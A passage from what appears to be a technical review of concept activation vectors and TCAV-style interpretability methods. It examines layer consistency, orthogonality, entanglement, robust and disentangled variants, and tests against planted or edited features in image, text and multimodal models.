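The relations between concepts were much more stable. When the study compared the full tables of similarities between concepts at two layers, the agreement was 0.98 to 0.99. The study also fitted a linear map from one layer to another on 75% of the concepts and tested it on the rest. For layers four apart, the mapped vectors had cosines of 0.79 to 0.91 with the actual vectors, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 without the map. Some of this agreement may come from shared noise, because the same texts produced the vectors at every layer.

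### Making the layers agree

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, treat disagreement between layers as a fault to repair. Their Global CAV combines a concept's CAVs from all layers into one vector, in three stages:

1. A separate autoencoder for each layer compresses the CAVs to a common length, because layers differ in size.
2. A second network moves the compressed CAVs for the same concept closer together and away from CAVs for random photographs.
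3. A third network merges them into a single vector, which the autoencoders' decoders then turn back into one CAV per layer.

The ordinary TCAV procedure then scores each of these new CAVs. In GoogLeNet, the scores for the class "zebra" became much more even across layers:

| Concept | TCAV, mean over layers | Standard deviation | Global CAV, mean over layers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
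| Dotted | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Striped | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Zigzagged | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

He and colleagues present this as a more reliable account of what influences the network's output. But the third stage trains the merged vector to minimise the variance of the TCAV scores across layers, the same quantity the table reports. A low variance therefore shows that the training worked, and it would appear whether or not the network was equally sensitive to stripes in every layer.

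Further experiments by He and colleagues suggest that training mostly imposes the agreement. The training goal also includes a term that keeps the new CAVs close to the old ones, and in the main results the variance term has three times the weight of this one. With equal weights, the standard deviation for stripes rises from 0.04 to 0.17, and with the weights reversed, it rises to 0.19, the same as for ordinary TCAV. Without the merging stage, it is 0.22. If the layers shared a concept that noise was hiding, bringing the CAVs closer together in the second stage should be enough to make the scores agree, but it isn't. When they removed the term that keeps the CAVs close to the originals, the scores collapsed to about 0.5 in every layer, which is consistent but uninformative about stripes.

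An attack on the method provides some evidence that doesn't follow directly from the training goal. He and colleagues altered the "dotted" pictures so that one layer would represent them more like stripes. The ordinary TCAV score for "zebra" at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, but the Global CAV score rose only from 0.38 to 0.49. This is an advantage if someone is tampering with the pictures, but the result covers only one concept in one class. A method that pulls every layer towards a common value will also respond less to a genuine change in a single layer.

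Three better tests are available. The first is to train the merging network on some concepts and classes and check whether scores agree for others, as the language model study did with its linear map. The second is to build Global CAVs from random photographs. If their scores are just as even across layers, evenness is not evidence of a real concept. The third would use the Elements dataset, whose classes have known definitions, to check whether the merged score for crosses falls on the correct side of the baseline.

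## What orthogonality does and does not show

The meaning of orthogonality depends on which two vectors the analyst compared, and orthogonal vectors don't necessarily represent unrelated things.

| Orthogonal vectors | What follows | What doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient and CAV | At this input, the output has no first-order response to a small step along the CAV | The output ignores the concept |
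| Activation and CAV | The concept classifier's output equals its offset | The input lacks the concept |
| Two CAVs | Moving an activation along one CAV doesn't change its dot product with the other | The two concepts are independent |

### A gradient orthogonal to the CAV

Let $v$ be a CAV of length one and let $h$ be the output as a function of the activation $a$. If $h$ is smooth and the activation moves a distance $\alpha$ along $v$, the output becomes

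$$h(a + \alpha v) = h(a) + \alpha\,(g \cdot v) + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^{\top} H v + \dots$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. A dot-product score of zero removes only the term in $\alpha$. The later terms are negligible for a very small step, but they can be large for a step as long as the one between a plain photograph and a striped one.

The output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so if the score is zero, a step along the CAV leaves the output exactly unchanged until the step reaches a bend. Suppose the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1)$, where $z$ is the position along the CAV. At $z = 0$ the slope is zero and a step of 1 changes nothing, but a step of 3 raises the output to 2, so the network does respond to the concept once $z$ exceeds 1.

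When the score is zero, taking a longer step along the CAV doesn't always reveal the concept's effect. Suppose the output is $a_1 a_2$, where $a_1$ measures how horse-like an animal is and $a_2$ how striped it is. The gradient is $(a_2, a_1)$, so with the CAV $(0, 1)$ the dot-product score is $a_1$. At the activation $(0, 5)$ the score is zero, and the output stays at zero however large $a_2$ becomes. At $(2, 5)$ the score is 2. To discover that the effect of stripes depends on $a_1$, an analyst has to try photographs with different values of $a_1$.

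Averaging the gradients over those photographs can hide the sensitivity again, because opposite effects cancel. If $a_1$ is 2 for half of the photographs and −2 for the other half, the average gradient is orthogonal to the CAV, although no individual gradient is. The root mean square of the scores is 2, which reveals the sensitivity.

Orthogonality is much stronger evidence when everything after the layer is linear. The gradient of a logit is then constant, so a score of zero means steps of any length along the CAV leave the logit unchanged, whatever the starting point. In practice an estimated score is almost never exactly zero, so the analyst still has to compare a small cosine with the random baseline.

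### Robust CAV

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, replaced the derivative with an actual step. Their method, Robust CAV, moves the activation a distance $\alpha$ along the CAV and measures the change in the softmax probability $p_k$ of class $k$:

$$s(x) = p_k\!\left(f_l(x) + \alpha\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}\right) - p_k\big(f_l(x)\big)$$

A step longer than 1 would detect the response of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)$, but it would still give zero for the product $a_1 a_2$ when $a_1$ is zero.

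A class's score is the fraction of its images with $s(x) \ge 0$, minus 0.5. An image with $s(x) = 0$ therefore counts as positive, whereas the TCAV score counts it as not positive. If the network were insensitive to the concept on every image, the class would get the highest possible score, 0.5.

Pfau and colleagues tested the method on images for which they could measure the network's true sensitivity. One dataset had pictures of clothing with added textures, such as spirals and zigzags. The other had microscope images of lymph node tissue, with the contrast raised for cancerous samples so that the network would learn to rely on contrast. To measure sensitivity, they changed each test image slightly, for example by altering its contrast by 3%, and recorded how much the network's prediction changed.

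| | Clothing textures | Tissue contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of images in the right order, Robust CAV | 64% | 92% |
| Pairs of images in the right order, TCAV | 53% | 45% |
| AUROC for the most sensitive quarter, Robust CAV | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| AUROC for the most sensitive quarter, TCAV | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The tissue results come from the layer where TCAV did worst. In the other three reported layers, TCAV ordered 68 to 70% of the pairs correctly and Robust CAV ordered 83 to 91% correctly.

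Pfau and colleagues conclude that the gradient's linear approximation fails even for small changes. Their own test of different step lengths on the tissue images points to another explanation:

| Step length | Average change in probability | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | 81% |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 91% |

As the step length increases from 0.1 to 10, the average change grows in proportion, as it would if the response were linear. The shortest step gives almost the same information as a directional derivative of the probability, yet it orders 81% of the pairs correctly, compared with 45% for TCAV at that layer. Step length therefore can't explain most of the gap.

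The choice of output and normalisation is a likely cause. The benchmark's true effects and Robust CAV's scores are both changes in the prediction, so both tend to shrink for images the network classifies with high confidence. Pfau and colleagues describe TCAV's score as an inner product in one place and as a cosine similarity in another. If they used the cosine, it would have removed this shrinkage and ranked the images differently.

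Robust CAV also replaces TCAV's t-test with a permutation test, which uses shuffled concept labels as the baseline. Both methods were checked on two cases where no effect was expected, texture for great white sharks and colour for aprons. TCAV gave significant results at every layer in both cases, while Robust CAV gave none after correction for multiple testing.

The permutation test reduced false alarms more than the finite step did. For texture and sharks, before the correction, Robust CAV's false alarm rate was 13% with the permutation test and 93% with a t-test. TCAV's rates were 60% and 100%. Counting these results as false alarms assumes that the network ignores texture when it recognises a shark, which nobody has established.

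A finite step also needs a length. Pfau and colleagues suggest one that changes probabilities by 0.001 to 0.1, which ties the step to the output rather than the concept. The length of a difference of means is a more natural choice, but a step that long may produce an activation that no photograph would.

### An activation orthogonal to the CAV

A linear classifier decides whether a photograph is striped from $v \cdot a + b$, not from $v \cdot a$ alone. With the CAV $(0.6, 0.8)$ and an offset of −5, four activations give:

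| Activation | Dot product with the CAV | Cosine with the CAV | Classifier output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| (1.5, 2) | 2.5 | 1 | −2.5 |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| (10, 0) | 6 | 0.6 | 1 |

The activation $(4, -3)$ is orthogonal to the CAV, and the classifier labels it "not striped". With an offset of +5, it would label the same activation "striped", so orthogonality alone can't show that the concept is absent. The activation $(3, 4)$ points in the same direction as the CAV but lies on the boundary between the two labels. The classifier labels only $(10, 0)$ "striped", although two of the other activations have a higher cosine with the CAV.

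The position of the origin is also partly arbitrary. An engineer can subtract a fixed vector from every activation and adjust the constants that the next layer adds so that no prediction changes. Subtracting $(3, 4)$ turns $(4, -3)$ into $(1, -7)$, whose dot product with the CAV is −5 instead of 0, so the two vectors are no longer orthogonal. Sensitivity scores don't have this problem, because moving the origin doesn't affect a gradient or a difference of means, and a classifier can compensate by changing its offset.

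Kim and colleagues checked what their CAVs had captured by sorting pictures by the cosine between each picture's activations and a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" CAV, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs often wear suits and ties. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a "model women" CAV, the top three all showed women. They hadn't trained the CAVs on any of these pictures. They suggest using the method to find biases in the concept examples.

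The dot product is safer than the cosine for this purpose. The offset is the same for every picture, so sorting by $v \cdot a$ gives the same order as sorting by the classifier's output, and moving the origin can't change it. The cosine also divides by the activation's length, which can change the order. In the table, it ranks $(1.5, 2)$ above $(10, 0)$, even though the classifier labels only $(10, 0)$ as striped.

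An analyst may still prefer the cosine if a few pictures have very long activation vectors. It helps to subtract the average activation first, because a cosine of zero then means that the picture is average along the CAV. Sorting pictures by cosine or dot product does not show whether the network uses the concept, because neither measure involves the gradient.

### Why related concepts get similar CAVs

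Two unrelated directions in a layer with thousands of activations are nearly orthogonal, so a cosine near zero between two CAVs is weak evidence of anything. CAVs for related concepts often have larger cosines. Kim and colleagues consider it natural that CAVs for concepts such as brown hair and black hair tend to be "far from orthogonal".

A large cosine can come from the photographs instead of the network. Suppose stripes move the activation along $(1, 0)$ and grass moves it along $(0, 1)$, so the true directions are orthogonal. Grass appears in 75% of the striped photographs and 25% of the others, and stripes appear in 75% of the photographs with grass and 25% of those without. The difference of means for stripes is then $(1, 0.5)$, because the two groups differ by half a unit of grass on average. For grass it is $(0.5, 1)$. The cosine between them is

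$$\frac{1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1}{1.25} = 0.8$$

An output with the gradient $(0, 1)$ doesn't respond to stripes at all, but its cosine score with this "stripes" CAV is 0.45.

Nicolson and colleagues call this problem entanglement. A CAV for "red" is entangled with "triangle" if pictures of triangles always have a larger dot product with that CAV than pictures without triangles. This definition compares one dot product with another, so it doesn't depend on the origin.

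One study of entanglement used three versions of its own Elements dataset, whose images each contain four simple shapes. In the first version, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely. In the second, only triangles can be red, but they can also be other colours. In the third, all triangles are red and no other shape is. The study trained a network on each version and averaged the cosines between repeated CAVs.

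The cosine between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" was not positive in the balanced version and was slightly positive when only triangles could be red. When the two concepts always occurred together, it was close to the cosine between repeated CAVs for a single concept.

Much of this follows from how Nicolson and colleagues made the probe sets. Every shape in a "red" picture is red, and its other properties are combinations allowed in that version of the dataset. When red and triangle always occur together, the "red" pictures and the "triangle" pictures both show only red triangles, so their CAVs have to match whatever the network has learned.

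The probe sets can also explain another of their observations, that CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts often have negative cosines. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the network has learned that a red shape can't be blue or green, so the "red" CAV also means "not blue and not green". But the same pattern appears if the network gives each of $k$ equally common colours its own orthogonal direction of the same length. The difference of means for red is the red direction minus the average of all the colour directions, and the cosine between any two such CAVs is

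$$-\frac{1}{k-1}$$

This is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six, which fits their finding that the negative cosines were weaker in a version with more colours. They too attribute the difference to the larger number of concepts in each group.

Entanglement also affects the TCAV score. In the balanced version, only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers for the class "striped triangles". When only triangles could be red, "red" also had a high score. Nicolson and colleagues consider this misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it is unlikely to have used colour.

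Perfect accuracy shows that the network doesn't need red, but red could still raise the logit. In that dataset a red shape is always a triangle, so colour is useful evidence. Showing the network a striped red square would be a more direct test.

The cosine between two CAVs also depends on the images used as examples without the concept. In a test on skin lesions, Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs for features that doctors label as regular, irregular or absent, using the "absent" images for contrast. The CAV for regular vascular structures had a cosine of 0.11 with the CAV for its opposite, irregular vascular structures, and a zero or negative cosine with every other CAV. The researchers suspect that the shared contrast images caused this pattern, because it disappeared when they used random images instead.

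Geometry supports their explanation. If the average activations of the regular, irregular and absent images are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two CAVs run from the "absent" corner to the other two corners, so the angle between them is 60 degrees and their cosine is 0.5, even though the concepts are opposites. Noise in the averages for the two concepts would lower the cosine. Nicolson and colleagues didn't trust the scores from either set of CAVs, because those trained against random images were only 50 to 65% accurate.

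### Forcing CAVs apart

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, train all the CAVs together and penalise any that aren't orthogonal. If $C$ is the matrix whose rows are the CAVs, scaled to length one, then $CC^{\top}$ contains the cosine between every pair. They minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\|CC^{\top} - I\|_F^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}}$ is the usual loss for fitting the CAVs, which in that paper is the pattern-based loss. The second term adds up the squared differences between $CC^{\top}$ and the identity matrix $I$, so it is zero when every pair of CAVs is orthogonal. The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method penalizes departures from orthogonality. An analyst can also give chosen pairs more weight.

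One test used VGG16 and ResNet18 on 40 labelled attributes in CelebA, a set of face photographs. After 300 rounds of training, the concept activation vectors (CAVs) were almost perfectly orthogonal, and the average AUROC for detecting the attributes had fallen only slightly.

In a separate test on VGG16, $\alpha$ ranged from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$. Values between $10^{-4}$ and 1 made the CAVs orthogonal and slightly raised the average AUROC, but at larger values the average AUROC collapsed. Among individual concepts, "pale skin" gained the most AUROC, "young" lost the most, and "black hair" hardly changed.

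The orthogonal CAVs also worked better for editing images. When Erogullari and colleagues used an image generator to add neckties to portraits, the original necktie CAV also added moustaches and glasses, while the orthogonal one mostly added just the necktie.

In another experiment, they stamped a date on 40% of photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that the network would associate the date with blond hair. They also added a white box to half of the photographs with a date and a tenth of those without. Using the original CAV to remove the date's direction from the activations helped only a little on photographs with a date and clearly reduced accuracy on clean ones. The network did well on both when they used the orthogonal CAV instead.

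These results are encouraging, but they don't show that orthogonal CAVs generally represent the concepts better. The earlier CAVs for stripes and grass, $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$, have a cosine of 0.8. Turning both outwards by the same angle until they are orthogonal gives $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the true directions.

Suppose instead that the true directions are $(1, 0)$ for stripes and $(0.8, 0.6)$ for grass, and that the photographs are perfectly balanced. The CAVs are then already correct, and their cosine is also 0.8. Turning them outwards until they are orthogonal changes the stripes CAV to about $(0.89, -0.45)$, which points towards more stripes and less of something else. An output with the gradient $(1, 2)$ rises by 1 for each unit of stripes, but its score with the new CAV is zero.

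The cosine between two CAVs can't distinguish these cases, so the analyst needs to know why the CAVs are similar. In the experiment with dates and boxes, the researchers created the correlation by adding two separate marks to the photographs, so pushing the CAVs apart was reasonable. Doing the same for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open", which also had very similar CAVs, is harder to justify. Smiling raises the cheeks and often opens the mouth, so a "smiling" direction without these changes no longer represents an ordinary smile.

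AUROC, which Erogullari and colleagues use as a proxy for correctness, doesn't show whether a CAV's direction is correct either, because a tilted CAV can detect a concept better than the correct one.

Fitting the two concepts together is a better remedy if the photographs have labels for both. The analyst predicts each activation from both labels at once:

$$a_i \approx s_i\,u + t_i\,w + b$$

where $s_i$ and $t_i$ are 1 if photograph $i$ contains stripes and grass respectively, and 0 otherwise. The fitted $u$ describes what changes with stripes when grass stays the same. In both of the examples above, this recovers the true directions without assuming that they are orthogonal. It needs enough photographs in which only one of the concepts is present, and it can't separate red from triangle if the two always occur together.

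Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *ICON decomposition* that forcing CAVs to be orthogonal treats a symptom, and that the underlying mistake is analysing one concept at a time. Two of them, Pahde and Samek, also worked on the disentangling method.

ICON considers all the concepts together and estimates how much of the variation in a layer each one explains. Its developers tried it on a network that had learned to associate a microscope artifact with melanoma, but whose training images contained no timestamps. They then tested the network on images in which timestamps and microscope artifacts often appeared together. ICON gave the timestamp less than 1% of the total importance, while the pattern-based CAV gave it about 9%. The share from an ordinary CAV ranged from 0.5% to 11% as the images changed.

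Rane and colleagues treat the CAV results as false positives caused by correlation. This explanation is less clear for the pattern-based CAV, whose share stayed at about 9% while the correlation between the two artifacts rose from 0.32 to 0.95. A network can also respond to something it has never seen. A timestamp, for example, adds edges and bright pixels that may affect the network's output. ICON can't rule this out, since it measures variation within a layer, not how the output responds.

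### Orthogonal CAVs and independence

Two orthogonal CAVs can both affect the output. If the gradient is $(2, 1)$, the CAVs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have dot-product scores of 2 and 1. Their cosine scores are 0.89 and 0.45, whose squares add up to 1.

The squared cosine scores of orthogonal CAVs at one input add up to at most 1, so each is a separate share of the gradient's squared length. This is an advantage of orthogonality, because the scores of overlapping CAVs count the same part of the gradient more than once. Replacing the CAV $(0, 1)$ with $(0.8, 0.6)$ would raise the total to 1.77.

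However, the effects of orthogonal CAVs can still interact. For example, if the output is $a_1 a_2$, the effect of a step along either axis depends on the position along the other.

Orthogonality doesn't imply statistical independence either. If every activation has the form $(s, s)$, its positions along $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are always equal, so they are perfectly correlated although the directions are orthogonal. Like the Mahalanobis cosine, correlation depends on $v_1^{\top}\Sigma\,v_2$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations.

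Orthogonality may even be a sign of correlation. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) cites experiments by Elhage and others on small artificial networks, in which features that often occurred together were especially likely to get orthogonal directions. CAVs for correlated concepts can still have large cosines because of the photographs used to compute them, even when the network's own directions are orthogonal, as with stripes and grass.

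In one comparison, orthogonality does show that two concepts can be read separately. The comparison is between the weights $w$ of a classifier for stripes and the displacement $u$ that adding grass causes. If $w \cdot u = 0$, adding grass doesn't change the classifier's output. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) uses the converse, that if changing the other concepts never affects the output of the classifier for one concept, that classifier's weights must be orthogonal to the displacements those changes cause. Both results concern only what a classifier can read from the layer, and the rest of the network may still combine stripes and grass in any way.

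A direction orthogonal to a concept's most obvious direction can also carry the concept. Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, studied gender in the language model GPT-J with pairs of sentences such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". The test takes the component of one sentence's activation along a candidate direction and swaps it into the other's. If that direction holds all the gender information the model uses, the prediction should switch completely.

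The direction from "he" to "she" in the model's output vocabulary worked on simple examples at the last layer but failed in the middle layers. Fabien concludes that more of the processing in the middle layers happens in directions orthogonal to it. Directions from ordinary classifiers did almost as badly. A middle-layer gradient orthogonal to the "he" to "she" direction would therefore be poor evidence that a prediction ignores gender.

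Causal independence concerns what happens when something changes, and neither of the two definitions here involves angles. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) gives a standard definition, under which changing one mechanism neither influences another nor gives any information about it. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) uses a weaker condition, that the effects of editing each concept separately add up to the effect of making all the edits together.

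Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) show in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that additive effects are not enough for independent control. They studied the sentence properties voice, tense, sentiment and subject area in the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For each property, they found the most closely related features in sparse autoencoders, then increased those features one at a time and in pairs.

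Changing two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00. But changing a single feature often affected several properties. Mueller and colleagues divided each feature's effect on its own property by the total of its effects on the others, and the average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across models and autoencoders. The total covers every possible value of the other three properties, so a ratio below 1 doesn't mean that any single side effect was larger than the intended one.

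These were autoencoder features, not CAVs, and the experiment didn't measure the angles between them. Mueller and colleagues still warn that methods that aim for orthogonal features may not find independent mechanisms. An analyst can run the same test on CAVs by taking a step along the stripes CAV and measuring how much the network's later layers and output change for grass as well as for stripes.

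## Testing scores against known or measured effects

There are three ways to check a sensitivity score against the network's behaviour. The strongest is to plant features in the training data, including useless ones, so that the analyst knows which could have helped the network. The next strongest is to edit inputs, for example by painting stripes onto a horse in an image and measuring the change in the output. This works on any trained network, but the edit may change other things too. The weakest is to edit activations by taking a step along a CAV, because the step usually follows the same CAV as the score. If a "stripes" CAV actually points towards grass, the score and the effect of the step will agree, but neither will measure the network's sensitivity to stripes.

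An edited input can also show why a score is wrong. Let $a$ be the activation before the edit, $a'$ the activation after it, and $g$ the gradient at $a$. The analyst compares the measured change in the output with two predictions. One is $g\cdot(a'-a)$, which uses the activation's actual movement. The other replaces that movement with a step of the same length along the CAV, so it equals the dot-product score times $\|a'-a\|$. Two examples from earlier sections show how different faults appear:

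| | Measured change | Prediction from the actual movement | Prediction from the CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted CAV: gradient (1, −1), movement (1, 1), CAV along (3, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Bend in the output: ReLU(z − 1), with z moving from 0 to 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If only the CAV's prediction is wrong, the error comes from the CAV. If the prediction from the actual movement is also wrong, the output doesn't respond linearly over the length of the edit. The cosine score doesn't correct either problem. It is 0.45 in the first example and undefined in the second because the gradient is zero.

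### Captions written into pictures

In an early test with planted features, Kim and colleagues wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different amounts of noise in the captions. Without noise, the caption always named the right class. At a noise level of 0.3, each picture had a 30% chance of having a random word as its caption instead. A network could learn to use the caption, the rest of the picture, or both.

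They estimated an image CAV from each class's pictures and a caption CAV from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. To find out what each network relied on, they measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. For cabs, accuracy was high at every noise level, and the image concept had a higher TCAV score than the caption concept in all four networks. For cucumbers, the accuracy and the image concept's TCAV score both rose with the noise. Saliency maps were much less informative. Fifty people shown maps for two of the networks identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

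Accuracy on pictures without captions is only an approximate ground truth. It measures how well a network can classify pictures without the caption, but not how much the caption affects its answer when present. A network could recognise every cab without a caption and still answer "cucumber" whenever that word appears at the bottom of the picture. Testing it on pictures with the wrong caption would reveal this.

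Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021) got a very different result in *Cause and Effect* when they included wrong captions in the test. They trained AlexNet, a 2012 image network, on pictures of dogs and cats whose captions always named the right animal, then tested it on pictures of both animals with either caption. At the fifth layer, the directional derivative of "dog" along the CAV for the "cat" caption was positive for every picture, which gives a TCAV score of 1. Taken at face value, this score means that a "cat" caption supports the answer "dog".

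The network's predictions indicate the opposite. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili trained a second classifier, with the same structure as the network's remaining layers, to detect the "cat" caption. They then scored how consistently a "dog" prediction ruled out a "cat" caption, on a scale where 1 means always and about 0.5 means no relation. The score was 0.96. Half of the dog images in the test had a "cat" caption, so a network that ignored captions should have scored much lower.

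Using the cosine can't fix this failure, because it always has the same sign as the dot product. The contrast examples may have caused the failure. The caption examples were words written on shuffled pixels, and if the contrast examples had no writing, the CAV may mostly represent white text, which also appeared on every dog in the training data. Alternatively, text may raise both logits but raise the "cat" logit more, as in the tiger example. Training the CAV on "cat" captions against "dog" captions would address the first problem, and differentiating the log-odds would address the second. A nonlinear concept classifier didn't help, because its directional derivatives gave similar results.

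The two caption experiments conflict less than they seem to. Kim and colleagues mainly compared concepts that could both support the class, so a CAV that represented only "some text" might have passed. A planted test should include a feature that lowers the output and one that the network has no reason to use. The FunnyBirds experiment lacked the second kind.

### Artifacts a network never learned

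In one test of ICON, Rane and colleagues added a microscope artifact to 0 to 90% of the melanoma pictures in a skin cancer dataset, in steps of 10%, and trained a VGG16 network on each version. To measure a network's reliance on the artifact, they subtracted its accuracy on clean pictures from its accuracy on pictures with the artifact added at the same rate as in training. The difference grew from 0.2 percentage points in the 10% version to 7.0 in the 90% version. ICON's share for the artifact at the logits rose from about zero to 43% across the ten networks. But the CAV scores differed only slightly and inconsistently between the clean network and the one trained on the 40% version.

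They then kept the clean network and changed only the test pictures, raising the correlation between the artifact and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's share for the artifact stayed below 1% in the last two layers. The share based on a linear classifier's accuracy rose to as much as 12%, and the shares based on both kinds of CAV stayed high but fluctuated.

The CAVs failed partly because of how Rane and colleagues scored them. They took each TCAV score's distance from 0.5 and doubled it, so scores of 0 and 1 both became an importance of 1. At the logits, as at any layer with only a linear step after it, a single CAV can only have a TCAV score of 0 or 1, so every concept gets the maximum importance, whether or not it is relevant. Dividing by the total over the 18 artifacts and classes would then give each about 6%, so correlation isn't needed to explain why an artifact the network never learned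 has a share of several per cent. Replacing the TCAV score with a mean dot product or mean cosine would fix this, because both can be close to zero.

Neither measure would remove the effect of a correlation between the artifact and melanoma. At the logits, a difference-of-means CAV is the gap between the average logits of pictures with and without the artifact. If nearly all the pictures with the artifact show melanomas, their average melanoma logit will be higher even if the network ignores the artifact. A better CAV would come from the same pictures with and without the artifact, or at least from pictures of melanomas alone.

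ICON avoids much of this problem by including the diagnosis among its concepts. When several concepts explain the same variation in a layer, it attributes that variation to the one that contributes most. This reduces false positives, but the rule is a convention, and it can lower the score of a weaker concept that the network uses.

Rane and colleagues also tested ICON on simulated pictures, using 90 small networks and a pool of 100 concepts, of which 85 had no effect on the picture. On an error scale from 0 (perfect agreement with the ground truth) to 1, ICON scored 0.22 in the layer before the output, and the best of seven other methods scored 0.39. The comparison favors ICON because the ground truth is each concept's share of the variation in a layer, which is what ICON estimates. Thirteen of the concepts affected the picture but were unrelated to the outcome, so a sensitivity score that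 correctly gave them zero would count as wrong wherever the layer still encoded them.

### The choice of probe set

The melanoma test used the same network throughout, so changes in the network's scores came from the pictures used to compute them. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) had already found that the choice of probe dataset can greatly change the explanation of a network (*Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*).

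In the stripes and grass example, suppose an output responds only to grass, and the true directions for stripes and grass are orthogonal and equally long. If grass is equally common in the striped and contrast photographs, the cosine score for stripes is zero. If grass is 25 percentage points more common in the striped photographs, the score is 0.24, and a difference of 75 points gives a score of 0.6. The dot-product score rises by the same factor, so switching measures doesn't help.

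A significance test can't detect a flaw that every run shares, so it helps to recompute the score with a second probe set from a different source. For example, if the first set shows striped animals outdoors, the second could show striped fabrics indoors.

### Edited restaurant reviews

*CEBaB* was an early large test that used human-written edits. Crowdworkers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing what each said about the food, service, ambiance or noise, one aspect at a time. For example, they could turn praise for the food into a complaint or remove any mention of the food. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. The real effect of an edit is the change in a language model's predicted probabilities for one to five stars, and each explanation method is tested on how well it predicts that change.

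For TCAV, the prediction is the tanh-scaled dot-product score described earlier, computed for each star rating. The benchmark compares the predicted changes with the real ones in three ways. The cosine distance is one minus the cosine between the two lists of changes, so it measures only direction. The size error compares only their lengths, and the Euclidean distance reflects both. This cosine compares changes in the output, not a gradient with a CAV. For BERT, the errors were:

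| Method | Cosine distance | Size error | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituting another review with the desired labels | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Regression on the aspect labels | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Removing the concept's directions from the representation | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

TCAV ranked sixth of seven methods on direction, last on size, and tied for fourth on Euclidean distance. Its directions were no better than random ones.

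A likely reason for TCAV's result is that its CAVs separate reviews that mention an aspect, favourably or not, from reviews that don't. Removing a complaint about the food raises BERT's predicted rating by 1.00 star on average, and removing praise lowers it by 0.82, so a CAV for "mentions the food" mixes opposite effects. TCAV also makes the same prediction for a review whatever the edit, while the methods that did well on both the direction and size of the effect had information about the intended change.

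The size error probably has a different cause. TCAV's Euclidean distance is only slightly larger than its size error even though its directions were poor, which happens when the predictions are close to zero. A dot-product score describes a step of length one, but a real edit may move the activation much further.

Replacing the dot product with the cosine would fix neither problem, because the cosine would still not account for which way the edit goes and would discard the gradient's length, which is needed to predict the size of the effect. A better choice would be the raw dot product of the gradient with the difference between the average favourable and average unfavourable review, because that difference vector has both a direction and a realistic length.

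### Edited pictures in multimodal models

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied dot-product scores to models that take pictures and text and answer in text. The method can test tens of thousands of concepts without hand-labelled examples. A separate model, trained to match pictures with captions, rates how well each picture fits a concept's name. A linear regression predicts this rating from the activations, and the CAV is the regression's weights scaled to length one. The score is the mean dot product between the CAV and the gradient of an answer's log-probability.

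The first test of the method used simple synthetic pictures with eight pairs of opposite features, such as red and green or square and circle. OpenFlamingo-4B, a multimodal model, was fine-tuned on datasets in which each feature predicted the label to a different degree, and the real effect of changing the feature was measured. Across 800 combinations of model and feature, the correlation between score and effect was 0.53. It was above 0.6 for six pairs, but the scores failed for the two position pairs, left/right and top/bottom.

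A correlation of 0.53 means that the scores explain about 28% of the variation in the effects. It doesn't show that the gradient adds anything, because a method that only correlated features with answers also worked well in the same test. The two methods differed in a second test, where one feature had a correlation of −0.8 with the label during training but a positive correlation in the pictures used for scoring. The dot-product score gave the correct sign for that feature's effect in 92% of 60 cases, compared with 18% for the correlational method.

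These scores also led to a successful prediction about photographs of skin. In a related model, concepts labelled "tattoo" and "purpura" raised the probability of "malignant". The pictures that best matched these concepts showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. At least one of the concepts was significant for darker skin with or without worked examples in the prompt, but neither was significant for lighter skin when the prompt included examples. Janizek and colleagues then added purple dots to generated pictures of skin, and the effect on the model's answers followed the same pattern.

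Janizek and colleagues didn't report the cosine, which might have given a different correlation in the synthetic test because separately fine-tuned models can have gradients of different lengths. Neither measure is likely to fix the failure on position. Models that match pictures with captions often handle position poorly, so the ratings behind those CAVs were probably unreliable.

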